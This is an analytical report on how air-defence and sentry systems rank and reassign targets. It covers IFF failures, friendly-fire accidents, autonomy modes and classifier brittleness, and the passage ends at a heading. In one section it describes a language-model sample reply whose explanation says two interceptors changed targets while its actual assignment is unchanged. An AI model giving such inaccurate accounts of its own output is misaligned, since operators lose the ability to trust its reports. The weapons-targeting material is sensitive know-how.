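Speed also affects which methods defences use in practice. Naeem, Masood and colleagues (2009) write in *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* that most semi-automated systems handle one target at a time using some kind of greedy method, and that this fails when many targets arrive together. Their program first matches each threat to the site best able to deal with it, then to a weapon at that site.

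*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which the weapons divide the targets among themselves, so no single computer has to make the whole assignment. Each launcher or drone calculates how much its best shot would take off the total and sends that figure to its neighbours as a bid. The highest bid for a target wins, and several bids can win at once if they are for different targets, because their gains add up. The remaining weapons then recalculate, and may bid to send a further weapon at a target that already has one. In simulations this gave better assignments than two earlier methods and used fewer messages, which matters because radio signals can give away a launcher's position.

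The launchers share only an identifying number and a value for each target. If a friendly aircraft entered the list with a high value, every launcher in range would therefore bid on it, and a correction would have to reach each launcher before it fired.

### Firing once, or looking between shots

The formula above is the static version of the problem, in which the defence knows all the threats, assigns its weapons once and does not consider what happens next. Dynamic versions include time, and may allow for later waves of attackers or for a second shot at attackers that survive the first. In the "shoot-look-shoot" version, the defenders fire, see what they hit, and then fire again.

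In the three-track example, the base does much better if it sees the result of its first shot before firing again. It fires one interceptor at the missile, with a 70 per cent chance of a hit. If the first interceptor hits, the base can send the second at the drone. If it misses, the second goes to the missile too. With the scores held fixed, the expected surviving value is 0.14, compared with 0.20 when the base fires both interceptors at the missile together. The missile's chance of being destroyed is 91 per cent either way, as Norkin points out for shots in sequence, but firing in sequence uses only 1.3 interceptors on it on average.

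The defenders need enough time to do this. An interceptor flying at 900 metres a second would meet track B after 25 seconds, leaving 75 seconds to assess the result and fire again. With only a few seconds' warning, the base would have to fire both interceptors at once. In simulation, Kline compared his methods with "shoot-shoot-look", a policy he considered realistic, which sends two interceptors as soon as a missile comes within range.

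*The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Hosein and Athans, 1989) measures the value of looking in a much larger example. An enemy fires 100 missiles, ten at each of ten equally valuable sites. The defence has 200 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.6. Spreading them evenly, two per missile, would save fewer than two sites on average, because a site survives only if the defence stops all ten missiles aimed at it. The best single salvo fires four interceptors at every missile aimed at five of the sites and none at the missiles aimed at the other five, which saves 3.9 sites on average.

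50 missiles reach their targets without the defence firing at them, even though it has correctly identified them as hostile. It leaves them alone because it is trying to save sites, and stopping one of the ten missiles aimed at a site is useless if another gets through. If it were trying to destroy as many missiles as possible, it would spread its fire evenly.

If the defence can observe the results of its first shots, it fires one interceptor at each of the 100 missiles, sees which survive, and then uses its other 100 interceptors. This saves at least 7.1 sites on average. Hosein and Athans conclude that this feedback roughly doubles the effectiveness of the defence.

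In *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence*, Lötter and van Vuuren (2016) agree with an earlier criticism that this model only solves the static problem repeatedly. They also note that it assumes the defenders see every hit and miss perfectly. In a real battle, a crew can mistake a hit for a miss and waste an interceptor on wreckage, or mistake a miss for a hit and drop a live attacker from the list.

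Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, studied how well simple rules do when a defence fires a fixed number of shots in each round and learns the results only at the end of it. The simplest rule spreads the shots as evenly as possible over the surviving threats. It needs only a list of those threats, without scores or kill probabilities. They proved that this rule is the best one if all the threats are equally hard to hit, or if the defence has no more than two shots per round. This holds whether the goal is to clear the sky quickly, to stop everything by a deadline, or to waste as few shots as possible.

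When threats differ in difficulty, spreading shots evenly can be a mistake. In one example from Chen and colleagues, there are three threats, three shots per round and three rounds. A single shot fails against the threats 90, 80 and 10 per cent of the time. The best opening for the deadline goal sends two shots at the hardest threat and one at the next, and ignores the easy one, which the defence can probably deal with later. Concentrating on the hardest threat can also be a mistake. With four threats, three shots and failure rates of 80, 40, 40 and 40 per cent, the best opening leaves the hardest alone and sends one shot at each of the others. They recommend rules that account for the difficulty of each threat when the defence knows it, and even spreading when it doesn't.

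Their threats all count equally, so spreading shots evenly can be best with two shots per round, even though the earlier formula sends both interceptors at track B. Spreading evenly therefore depends heavily on how tracks are chosen for the list. If tracks A, B and C are all on the list and there are three interceptors, spreading evenly sends one at the friendly jet immediately, while the value formula would not fire at the jet until the sixth interceptor.

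### What reorders the list

A firing order is correct only at the moment the computer calculates it. Kline reviews a 1987 model by Chang and colleagues that recalculates in stages. At each stage, the model adds new arrivals to the target list, removes destroyed targets, and subtracts the interceptors fired from the stock. The values and kill probabilities can also change between stages. The model doesn't represent a change of identity separately, so such a change can only enter as a new value.

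The three-track example shows how each kind of change affects the firing order. Each case starts from the plan to send both interceptors at the missile.

- **A new track.** A second missile appears with a score of 0.50. A first shot at it is worth 0.35, far more than the 0.12 from a second shot at track B, so one interceptor switches to the new missile.
- **A hit or a miss.** If the first interceptor destroys track B, the drone moves to the top. If it misses, track B stays there.
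- **A changed label.** The friendly jet stops answering IFF queries and its probability of being hostile rises. Once it passes about 29 per cent, a first shot at the jet is worth more than a second shot at the missile. The computer would then assign an interceptor to an aircraft that is still more likely to be friendly than hostile.
- **An emptying magazine.** With one interceptor left, the missile gets it, and the drone gets nothing unless the missile disappears from the list.

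The scores also change when nothing new happens, because urgency rises as objects approach. After 40 seconds on the same courses, the missile's score would rise from 0.57 to 0.95, the drone's from 0.12 to 0.15 and the jet's from 0.03 to 0.05.

Naeem and colleagues' system starts an evaluation when, among other events, a threat score crosses a threshold or a weapon's status changes between free to fire and on hold. A commander can therefore reorder a battery's targets by changing the weapons control status, even if no track has changed.

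Timing can also move a lower-ranked track ahead of a higher one. Lötter and van Vuuren give each weapon-threat pair a firing window, the period in which the weapon could hit the threat. The window depends on the terrain, the weather, the weapon's position and the threat's predicted path. The weapon also needs time to set up beforehand. If a base has three interceptors and the drone is about to fly behind a hill, the base might fire at the drone first, even though the missile is the greater danger.

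Some of the models that Lötter and van Vuuren review hold weapons back for threats not yet detected, with a penalty that grows the longer a weapon waits. A track may then get no interceptor even though the launchers are not empty. Lötter and van Vuuren's own model balances three goals, which they chose after surveying military experts: reducing the chance that high-priority threats survive, keeping down the cost of ammunition, and leaving every weapon with enough ammunition to fire again. These goals conflict, so the software proposes assignments and a fire control officer decides.

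Constant reordering can also keep a gun from firing. If two tracks have nearly equal scores, small errors in the radar data can make them swap places at every update, so the gun keeps turning from one to the other. Naeem and colleagues limit this by allowing each weapon one locked target and one waiting in a queue.

### Programs that learn which target to choose

A program trained by trial and error can learn this kind of timing without anyone writing a rule for it. In Palmas's simulation of a drone swarm, each of the four guns takes time to turn and half a second to recharge. The sensors correctly classify a drone with a medium-sized explosive charge only 40 per cent of the time.

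Palmas compared the trained program with a hand-written rule in 500 simulated attacks:

| Average over 500 attacks | Hand-written rule | Trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, as a share of the most possible | 52.1% | 40.7% |
| Time the guns spent locked on a target | 53.3% | 66.8% |
| Use made of the weapons | 55.0% | 63.3% |

The program cut the damage by about 22 per cent, though two-fifths of the possible damage still occurred. The drones might also have been easier to stop than real attackers, since each followed a preset path and did not react to the defence.

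Part of the gain may come from the weakness of the rule. The rule scores a drone by its distance from the zones, the value and size of each zone, and the drone's explosive power. It ignores speed and heading, so a drone flying at 30 metres a second gets the same score as one at 10 metres a second in the same place. It also gives a drone the same score for all four guns, wherever they are pointing. The program receives the drones' recent positions and the angle of each gun, so it can identify which drones are fast and which are close to a gun's line of fire. A rule that used this information might close some of the gap.

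Palmas bars the program from choosing drones that the guns have already destroyed or that have already hit something, which made it learn about ten times faster. The training includes no friendly tracks. A designer could use the same mechanism to bar them, but it would work only if they were identified correctly. Palmas intends the program to advise human operators, who would approve or change its choices.

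### Asking a language model

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center used GPT-4o-mini for this task. It is a small general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and old by late-2026 standards. In their simulation, ten interceptors already in flight defend three sites against ten incoming targets.

A conventional program calculates the distances, closing speeds and times to impact and puts them in a prompt, together with each target's threat level, each site's priority and the previous assignment. The prompt includes instructions to protect high-priority sites, give each interceptor exactly one target, and keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. The model outputs a row of ten numbers, one target for each interceptor. Software checks the format and prompts the model again if there is an error.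 After repeated errors or delays, a conventional solver takes over.

Each query took one to two seconds, which Autenrieb and Ostermann consider fast enough because such systems typically update assignments about every one or two seconds. The interceptors destroyed all ten targets before any reached a site, and conventional methods did about equally well.

This is weak evidence that the language model added anything. The test used one scenario, and the targets did not manoeuvre. The first assignment came from a conventional solver or a random draw, and the prompt then told the model to avoid changes. If the first assignment was good, a program that repeated it would probably have succeeded too. Autenrieb and Ostermann leave thorough comparison with established methods to future work.

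Their paper also includes a sample reply to illustrate the format. The row of numbers is identical to the previous assignment, but according to the explanation below it, interceptors 4 and 8 have new targets. The sample may be only a mock-up, but the software's format check would accept such a reply, and an operator who read the explanation would believe that two interceptors had changed course when none had. The checks test whether an assignment is valid, not whether it is good.

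### Bombs that chose again in flight

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested weapons that reassign themselves. The Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, fitted Small Diameter Bombs, which are normally guided to a fixed location, with a radio, a processor and a seeker that can find GPS jammers. Before the flight, a mission planner loaded rules of engagement and a list of approved "plays", which are set behaviours that a group of bombs can switch on under certain conditions.

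In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 dropped two of these bombs. They made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their software applied the preloaded rules, determined that the jammer was not the highest-priority target, and picked two others. The bombs hit neither because incorrectly loaded weapon software kept the new target locations from reaching the navigation system. Both flew to a fail-safe location instead. Choosing targets and steering were separate steps, and a fault between them left the bombs following an older instruction, which was safe here because the planners had prepared for a failure.

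The team corrected the software and dropped four bombs in the second test on 19 February 2021. According to AFRL, the bombs identified a "pop-up" target, one that appeared during the mission, then divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. AFRL says the technology lets weapons respond to changes "without real-time human intervention". The laboratory also cancelled planned flights with a decoy missile and moved the programme towards a simulation environment called the Colosseum.

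The third and last bomb test, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 25 May 2021, used six bombs from two F-16s. This time a ground station messaged the bombs in flight, directing them to a new high-priority target (AFRL, 2021). Two bombs hit one target together, and two others hit separate targets at coordinated times. People on the ground could therefore change the order after release, at least while the radio link worked.

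AFRL called the bombs semi-autonomous because they followed preset rules and used only approved plays. Under the Department of Defense's definition, the bombs in the February test would count as semi-autonomous only if planners had already selected the pop-up target, for instance as one of a specific group. AFRL did not disclose whether they had. Its published accounts also mention no friendly or protected objects on the range, so they don't show how the bombs would have treated one.

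## What do sentry guns and close-in weapons decide on their own?

Guns that defend a single ship, base or stretch of border use simpler rules than the bombs in the Golden Horde tests. Most check an object's position, movement and rough appearance, but few can check whose side it is on. A close-in weapon, the last gun a ship or base can use against an incoming missile, has only seconds to fire. A sentry gun watches a boundary for people on foot and usually has minutes, so it is much easier to get a person's approval before firing.

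### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx is an American radar-guided gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, and many navies use it against missiles that have got past their other defences. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes three tests that its software applies to each object on the radar:

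1. Is the object getting closer?
2. Will it hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path?
3. Is its speed within set limits?

The gun engages only objects that pass all three tests, and the crew can change the speed limits by hand. When several objects pass, close-in weapons generally engage the most imminent threat first.

None of these tests identifies the target. An airliner crossing high overhead fails the second one, but a friendly jet flying low and straight at the ship could pass all three and be ranked first. According to SIPRI, identification friend or foe (IFF) is uncommon on close-in weapons, so friendly aircraft have to be protected in other ways. Air defence crews generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft into their systems, which mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Newer Phalanx guns also have infrared and daylight cameras, so a sailor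 with enough time can look at what the gun is tracking.

The land version, called Centurion, protects bases and fires only at incoming projectiles, whereas the ship gun can also fire at small attack boats. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun fires without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can stop it. In manual mode, it tracks objects and should sound an alarm but does not fire by itself, according to an unnamed official in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. SIPRI assumes that supervised automatic fire is standard for close-in weapons, but Glenn Brindel, captain of the American frigate USS Stark, normally avoided it. He told reporters that his crew usually kept the Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft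 that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew was switching the Phalanx to automatic when the first missile exploded.

### Two Phalanx accidents

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri when Iraqi forces on shore fired an anti-ship missile, which a British warship shot down. During the attack, the Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses radar-guided missiles, and the Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship, according to the Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*. One went through a bulkhead and a guest cabin, but nobody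 was injured.

The Department of Defense calls this a malfunction but does not identify the fault. Chaff drifts slowly, so it should have failed the speed test unless the crew had set the lower limit very low or the radar had misread the cloud. The gun hit the Missouri because the ship was behind the chaff, not because it had selected the ship as a target. The three tests don't cover what lies beyond the target, so the gun could hit a friendly ship even when it had chosen its target correctly.

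The second accident happened during an exercise in the Pacific on 4 June 1996. An American A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri, whose crew was supposed to identify the jet first, then find the target and fire at it. The Phalanx locked onto the jet instead and shot it down. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives an American figure of about 2.5 miles and a Japanese figure of 100 metres for the distance between the jet and the target it was towing. The jet was flying at 340 knots, or about 175 metres a second, so the target was either 23 seconds behind it or little more than half a second. In both cases the jet was in front, so a gun that takes the most imminent threat first would choose it. The three tests do not distinguish an aircraft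 from the target it is towing.

Officials first suspected a mechanical fault, but the Japanese investigation blamed two officers. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), the gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire before the crew had contacted the jet to confirm its position, and the captain failed to notice the mistake. Unlike in the Jarrett's case, a person had approved the shot, but the approval was of little use because nobody had first checked which of the two objects the gun was pointing at.

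### Guns on borders

SIPRI found only three models of sentry gun in 2017, two South Korean and one Israeli.

| | SGR-A1 | Super aEgis II | Sentry Tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and date completed | South Korea, 2006 | South Korea, 2010 | Israel, 2007 |
| Sensors | Low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors | Colour camera, thermal sensor, laser rangefinder | Digital and infrared cameras |
| What it detects | People, by heat and movement | People, by heat and movement | People, by heat and movement |
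| Who approves firing | An operator, according to the maker; some reports disagree | An operator, in the mode that customers use | An operator |

The Sentry Tech, which Israeli forces used along the border with Gaza, alerts an operator when it detects a person in the area it watches. The operator then takes control, can speak to the person through the gun's audio equipment, and decides whether to fire. SIPRI describes the same procedure for the SGR-A1, which reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander. SIPRI suggests that all three guns, as used, are closer to armed surveillance systems than to independent weapons. None of the public accounts explains how the software would rank several intruders. Where an operator approves each shot, the operator presumably chooses the order.

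Whether the SGR-A1 can fire by itself is disputed. Its maker, Samsung Techwin, said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, also described the robot as firing on a human's command. Alexander Velez-Green, then an intern at the Center for a New American Security, reached a different conclusion in *The South Korean Sentry* (2015), citing a report written for the US Office of Naval Research and several press accounts of an autonomous mode. He also quotes the leader of the Samsung team, who said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot".

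Velez-Green takes this remark to imply that the robot could make the decision. The remark is weak evidence, because an engineer could say the same about a robot without that ability. The maker's denial is not strong evidence either because, as Velez-Green points out, neither Samsung nor South Korea could easily admit to an autonomous mode after the bad press about killer robots.

Sources also disagree about where the guns have been used. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010), citing South Korean army officials, reports a trial at a guard post on the southern side of the demilitarized zone (DMZ), the strip that separates the two Koreas. SIPRI says that the army never fielded the guns in the zone, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there, and that the SGR-A1 had been retired by 2017. Both may be right if the trial was small and led to no wider deployment.

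The Super aEgis II can rotate 360 degrees and reportedly detects a person at 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night. Its maker, DODAAM, has exported it to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it protects air bases and other important sites.

### "Anything that moves here"

None of these guns can tell a soldier from a civilian. A gun can still use a very crude test where almost everyone who enters is an enemy. Velez-Green reports that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy. He defends this because the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it, and because most North Korean refugees leave through China. He would not use the same program on the border between the United States and Mexico, where very few people crossing are military threats.

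The accuracy of such a test depends on who enters the zone, even if the sensors are perfect. Suppose 40 people enter a closed zone in a year: 36 infiltrators, two defectors, a lost farmer and a repairman. A gun that fired at all of them would be wrong four times, or 10 per cent of the time. If four infiltrators and four other people entered the next year, a gun with the same software would be wrong half the time.

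Even the DMZ may not be as clear as the test requires. StrategyPage (2020), a military commentary site, wrote that most incidents there involve North Koreans trying to escape and settle in the South. Velez-Green writes that "most" refugees go another way, which implies that some do cross the DMZ. A defector and an infiltrator on foot look the same on a heat sensor, so a gun that fired automatically would target both.

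Designers have added exceptions for people the gun should spare. The first is for people with permission to be there. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the SGR-A1 presumes that anyone who enters is an enemy, then uses voice recognition and an access code to identify them. This has the same weakness as an IFF query, because a soldier who is injured, has forgotten the code or can't hear the challenge over the wind will seem the same as an enemy. DODAAM was working on software to recognise friends by their uniforms, but that would not help a civilian, and an enemy could wear a friendly uniform.

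The second exception is for surrender. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise a person who drops a weapon and raises both arms. It may not recognise a wounded soldier who can't do this, or one who is crawling or carrying an injured friend. The law of war also protects anyone too badly wounded to fight, even if they can't make the gesture. No public figures appear to exist on how often the recognition works, particularly at night and at long range.

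For a Phalanx, the equivalent of the closed zone is the airspace near the ship where no friendly aircraft should be. Nobody can fence it off, and a friendly pilot may enter it because of damage, a navigation error or, as with the Yugiri, an exercise that required it.

Operators can switch a gun off, but Velez-Green concedes that this would probably come too late for the first people it wrongly fired at. The Yugiri's Phalanx was firing 50 rounds a second, so an operator who took two seconds to react would have stopped it after 100 rounds. Velez-Green proposes using supervised automatic guns only where civilians do not travel or where a force can keep them out. He also argues that a gun that waits for approval could fail against several groups attacking at once, or give a sniper time to escape.

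SIPRI describes a similar split among lawyers. Some think a gun that can't recognise civilians or weigh proportionality can never lawfully fire by itself. Others think it can if there is good reason to expect no civilians and the force would be proportionate. The second view depends on facts about the zone that may change after the gun is installed.

### Anti-drone turrets

Cheap attack drones have created a new market for automatic guns. The Bullfrog, made by the American company Allen Control Systems, is a turret that combines an ordinary machine gun with cameras and image-recognition software. According to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, the software detects and tracks drones, and the operator only has to give the command to fire. The gun has an effective range of up to 800 metres, and the company says shooting down a drone costs about $10.

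Several forces have bought or are testing the Bullfrog. United24 Media reported that the US Marines were rolling out ten. US Special Operations Command ordered some for boats and other vehicles in September 2025, according to Defense One's *SOCOM to get robotic anti-drone turret for maritime platforms* (2025). Janes reports that the US Army plans to study fitting them to five types of vehicle. Defence Blog's *Bullfrog counter-drone turrets headed to South Korea and UAE* reports two foreign customers.

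The maker describes a gun that does more than wait for a command. DroneLife's *Bullfrog™ System Showcases Advanced Autonomous Capabilities at Department of Defense Technology Event*, about a 2024 demonstration in Indiana, describes the system as autonomously detecting, tracking, identifying and destroying drones within seconds. Both accounts could be accurate if the turret can perform every step but the Marines leave the last one to a person.

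Accounts of Ukraine's Sky Sentinel turret also differ on how much it does on its own. Its developers say that, once it has radar data, the turret "detects, tracks, calculates the trajectory, and fires", as Kyiv Post reported. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026), a summary of an official study, also describes a heavy machine gun that detects, tracks and engages drones autonomously. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* reports that the country's military AI centre wants autonomous turrets while "humans still pull the trigger". None of these accounts establishes whether Ukrainian crews let the turret fire on its own in combat.

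Time is short in either mode. The Shahed, the main attack drone that Sky Sentinel is meant to stop, flies at less than 200 km/h, or about 55 metres a second. If one flew straight at a gun with a range of 800 metres, the gun would have about 15 seconds to hit it. The developers say that Sky Sentinel can also engage targets flying at 800 km/h, and these would cover the same distance in less than four seconds. An operator would have to approve the shot before the target came into range, or use some of those seconds to decide.

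Public descriptions of both turrets do not explain how the software chooses between several drones or how it treats a friendly one. Treating any drone in the area as a target is reasonable at a power station that no friendly drone should approach. It is much riskier on a boat or truck moving among troops who fly their own small drones, often without IFF. A turret on a vehicle also applies the same rule in places that nobody has cleared.

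### What a gun can do and what its crew lets it do

A gun's hardware and software determine whether it can fire without approval, but whether its crew allows it to depends on the mode they have selected and their orders about when they may change it. Just Security notes that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous in the field "by doctrine and policy alone". Aegis ships have a fully automatic mode, which SIPRI says the US Navy reserves for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

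The Super aEgis II is the sentry gun whose autonomy is best documented. DODAAM originally designed it to carry out every step by itself, including a spoken warning. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company introduced three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to fire. In the second, the gun acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time. According to DODAAM, which sells the gun, all its customers used the first mode, but this claim dates from before 2017. StrategyPage later reported that the company could change most of the safety features at a customer's request.

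Users can also let a weapon do more on its own than its maker says it is meant to. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator carries out precision strikes with its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had chosen its own targets, which STM disputes.

An outside engineer could examine a gun and establish that it can fire by itself, but would find it harder to check which mode it operates in, because a crew can change the mode in seconds and leave no visible sign. United States rules depend on both capability and mode, and they exempt many supervised defensive weapons from the senior review required for other autonomous weapons.

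Settings other than the mode also matter. A Phalanx crew can expose more kinds of aircraft to automatic fire by widening the speed limits, and a commander can change who counts as a target by redrawing a closed zone, without moving the gun or changing its software.

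## What happens when a classification changes, and is "do not attack" a rule or a weight?

A defence system can reclassify a friendly jet as "unknown" on its way home, even if the pilot does nothing differently. Whether the system then fires at the jet depends on how its software handles the new label and how its designers wrote the instruction "do not attack". They can write it as a rule, which removes a track from the target list, or as a weight, which lowers the track's score but leaves it on the list.

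### How labels go wrong

The simplest failure is a lost reply, when a transponder stops answering IFF queries while the crew believes it is working. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), thought that the jet's IFF had most likely lost power, and that some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew had to know about the fault to use it.

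Even rare failures matter when traffic is heavy. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units in the 2003 Iraq war, which gave the batteries millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in a million observations would still have produced several wrong labels. The board also judged that Mode 4, the encrypted IFF of the time, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises.

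Track numbers cause a different kind of error. Crews and data links refer to an aircraft by its number. When two ships share radar pictures, the software must work out which tracks are the same object, drop the duplicate numbers and later reuse them. Anyone who asks about an old number may then get a correct report about another aircraft. This happened on the cruiser USS Vincennes before it shot down an airliner in 1988, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. Early tests of the newer Mode 5 identification system still produced swapped tracks and false targets, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons testing office, DOT&E.

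A label can also be defined too broadly. In 2003 the Patriot software recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by their flight profile, their lack of an IFF reply and other characteristics. The criteria covered the many types of these missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending to land could meet them. The British inquiry wanted criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Those would have protected more aircraft but might have missed a missile nobody knew Iraq had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, adds that a series of tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not cover it.

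Some labels are right at first and then go out of date. If a jet flies at 240 metres a second, a report that is 30 seconds old puts it about 7 km from where it is now. People rely on old evidence too. *Who Goes There* reports that in training exercises, an air defence unit that had just come under attack was much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

Networks can spread one sensor's error to every unit connected to them. A shooter who gets an identification from another unit often has no way to check it, as when artillery crews rely on a forward observer. The error may also look better supported than it is. Suppose a ship gives a track a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, then receives a radar reading that is six times as common from hostile aircraft as from friendly ones. The probability should rise to 40 per cent. If the same reading arrives again through a second unit and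 the software counts it as new evidence, the calculated probability rises to 80 per cent.

Correct labels may also fail to reach other units. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* reports that in a 2013 exercise, some systems with Mode 5 couldn't pass their identifications directly over Link 16, a widely used military data link, because the services had installed different versions of the message standard. One unit could therefore have identified an aircraft as friendly while another had not.

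An opponent can cause some of these errors on purpose, for instance by imitating harmless traffic or interfering with sensors. Systems that rely on a single kind of evidence are the most vulnerable.

### Learned classifiers in unfamiliar conditions

Newer systems often classify objects with a neural network trained on labelled examples. Such a network can do very well on data that resemble its training set and badly on anything else.

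*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured this on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained the network on vehicles in two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on vehicles in a factory area, a town and woodland. Random guessing would be right about 2.5 per cent of the time.

| What the network could see | Accuracy in the training settings | Accuracy in new settings |
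|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

With the vehicles blacked out, the network could still identify three-quarters of them in the training settings, because the ground around each vehicle type had its own texture. In new settings the ground led to errors, and blacking out the background improved the results. A larger model trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 16.8 per cent on whole images.

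Changing the viewing angle had a similar effect. When the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest angle in the training images, average accuracy was 57 per cent. It was 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

Shaya's most worrying result is about gaps in the training set. In one test, 30 vehicle types had training images taken at the test angle, and 10 had only images taken 45 degrees away from it. The network got 69 per cent right on the 30 types, so a user would have thought it fairly competent. On the other 10 it got 9 per cent right, and it gave almost nine out of ten of their images the name of one of the 30. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, though the experiment recorded only which names the network gave, not how sure it was. The network also had to choose one of the 40 names, so it could not answer "unknown".

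Drone-detection cameras have the same problem. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), Lenhard, Kels and Koch of the German Aerospace Center trained detection software on several public sets of thermal video and tested each version on all of them. A detector tested on the same set it had trained on missed 54 per cent of the drones, and 3 per cent of its detections were false. One trained on a different set but tested on this one missed 89 per cent. The lowest miss rate any model had on this set was 42 per cent, but 37 per cent of that model's detections were false, so it caught more drones mainly by raising more false alarms.

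Detection depended heavily on conditions. The first detector missed 12 per cent of drones over water and 64 per cent in front of buildings. It also lost drones whose temperature matched their surroundings. In one frame, it marked an aircraft as a drone and missed the real drone. In another sequence, when the camera automatically changed its contrast, a detector lost a drone that was still visible.

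These tests judged each frame separately, so software that links frames into a track would recover some of the misses. They also used public datasets, not a military system. Even so, published scores may be too high. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) examines software that identifies drones by their radio signals. Researchers often cut one long recording into pieces and put some in the training set and some in the test set. The classifier can then score well by recognising the recording's background noise and particular drone, and may fail on another drone of the same model.

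### Jet C stops replying

Suppose the base in the earlier examples loses the IFF reply from C, the returning friendly jet. Before the loss, missile B ranks first with a score of 0.57, followed by drone A with 0.12 and the jet with 0.03. The jet's score is low because its probability of being hostile is only 0.05. The base has two interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of hitting any of the three, and both are assigned to the missile.

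The software needs to know how often friendly transponders fail. Suppose the designers assumed 2.3 per cent, and that a hostile aircraft never replies. Bayes' rule for a missing signal, which *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) sets out for radar echoes, then gives:

P(friendly, given silence) = (0.023 × 0.95) ÷ (0.023 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05) = 0.30

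The probability that the jet is hostile has risen from 0.05 to 0.70. Its score is now 0.70 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.42, which moves it from third place to second. A first shot at the jet would reduce the total threat by 0.29, while a second shot at the missile would reduce it by only 0.12, so the second interceptor goes to the friendly jet.

The jet hasn't changed course, and other assumed failure rates give other results:

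| Assumed failure rate | Probability that C is hostile | C's score | C's rank | Second interceptor goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.70 | 0.42 | Second | Jet C |
| 15% | 0.26 | 0.16 | Second | Missile B |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.09 | Third | Missile B |

The base fires at its own jet if the assumed failure rate is below about 13 per cent. Designers may not know the true rate that precisely. Colby (1972) used equipment in a van to test aircraft transponders and found that 2 out of 17 military ones did not work, compared with 31 out of 504 on private and other general-aviation aircraft and 1 out of 28 on airliners. The military result is about 12 per cent, but a sample of 17 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1.5 to 36 per cent, which covers every row of the table. Those transponders are also half a century old. Ground tests may not predict failures in the air, since the British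 jet's IFF had passed its check before take-off in 2003.

The starting probability matters as much as the failure rate. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles in 2003 at about 4,000 to 1. A system that started from that ratio would calculate only a 1 per cent chance that the silent jet was hostile, even with the 2.3 per cent failure rate.

If the software queries the jet again, gets no answer and treats this as fresh evidence, its estimate of the probability that the jet is hostile rises from 0.70 to 0.99. But a transponder that has lost power will fail every query, so a second silence adds hardly any information. The cautious design makes the same error, but its estimate rises more slowly. With a 30 per cent failure rate, a second silence raises the probability from 0.15 to 0.37, which ranks the jet above the drone.

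Software that stores earlier replies can avoid much of this. An enemy can seldom send a valid encrypted reply, so a track that returned one a minute ago is probably a friend whose transponder has just failed. That inference fails if the software has swapped the track with another aircraft's, so it is worth checking for a swap before changing the label.

### A penalty or a rule

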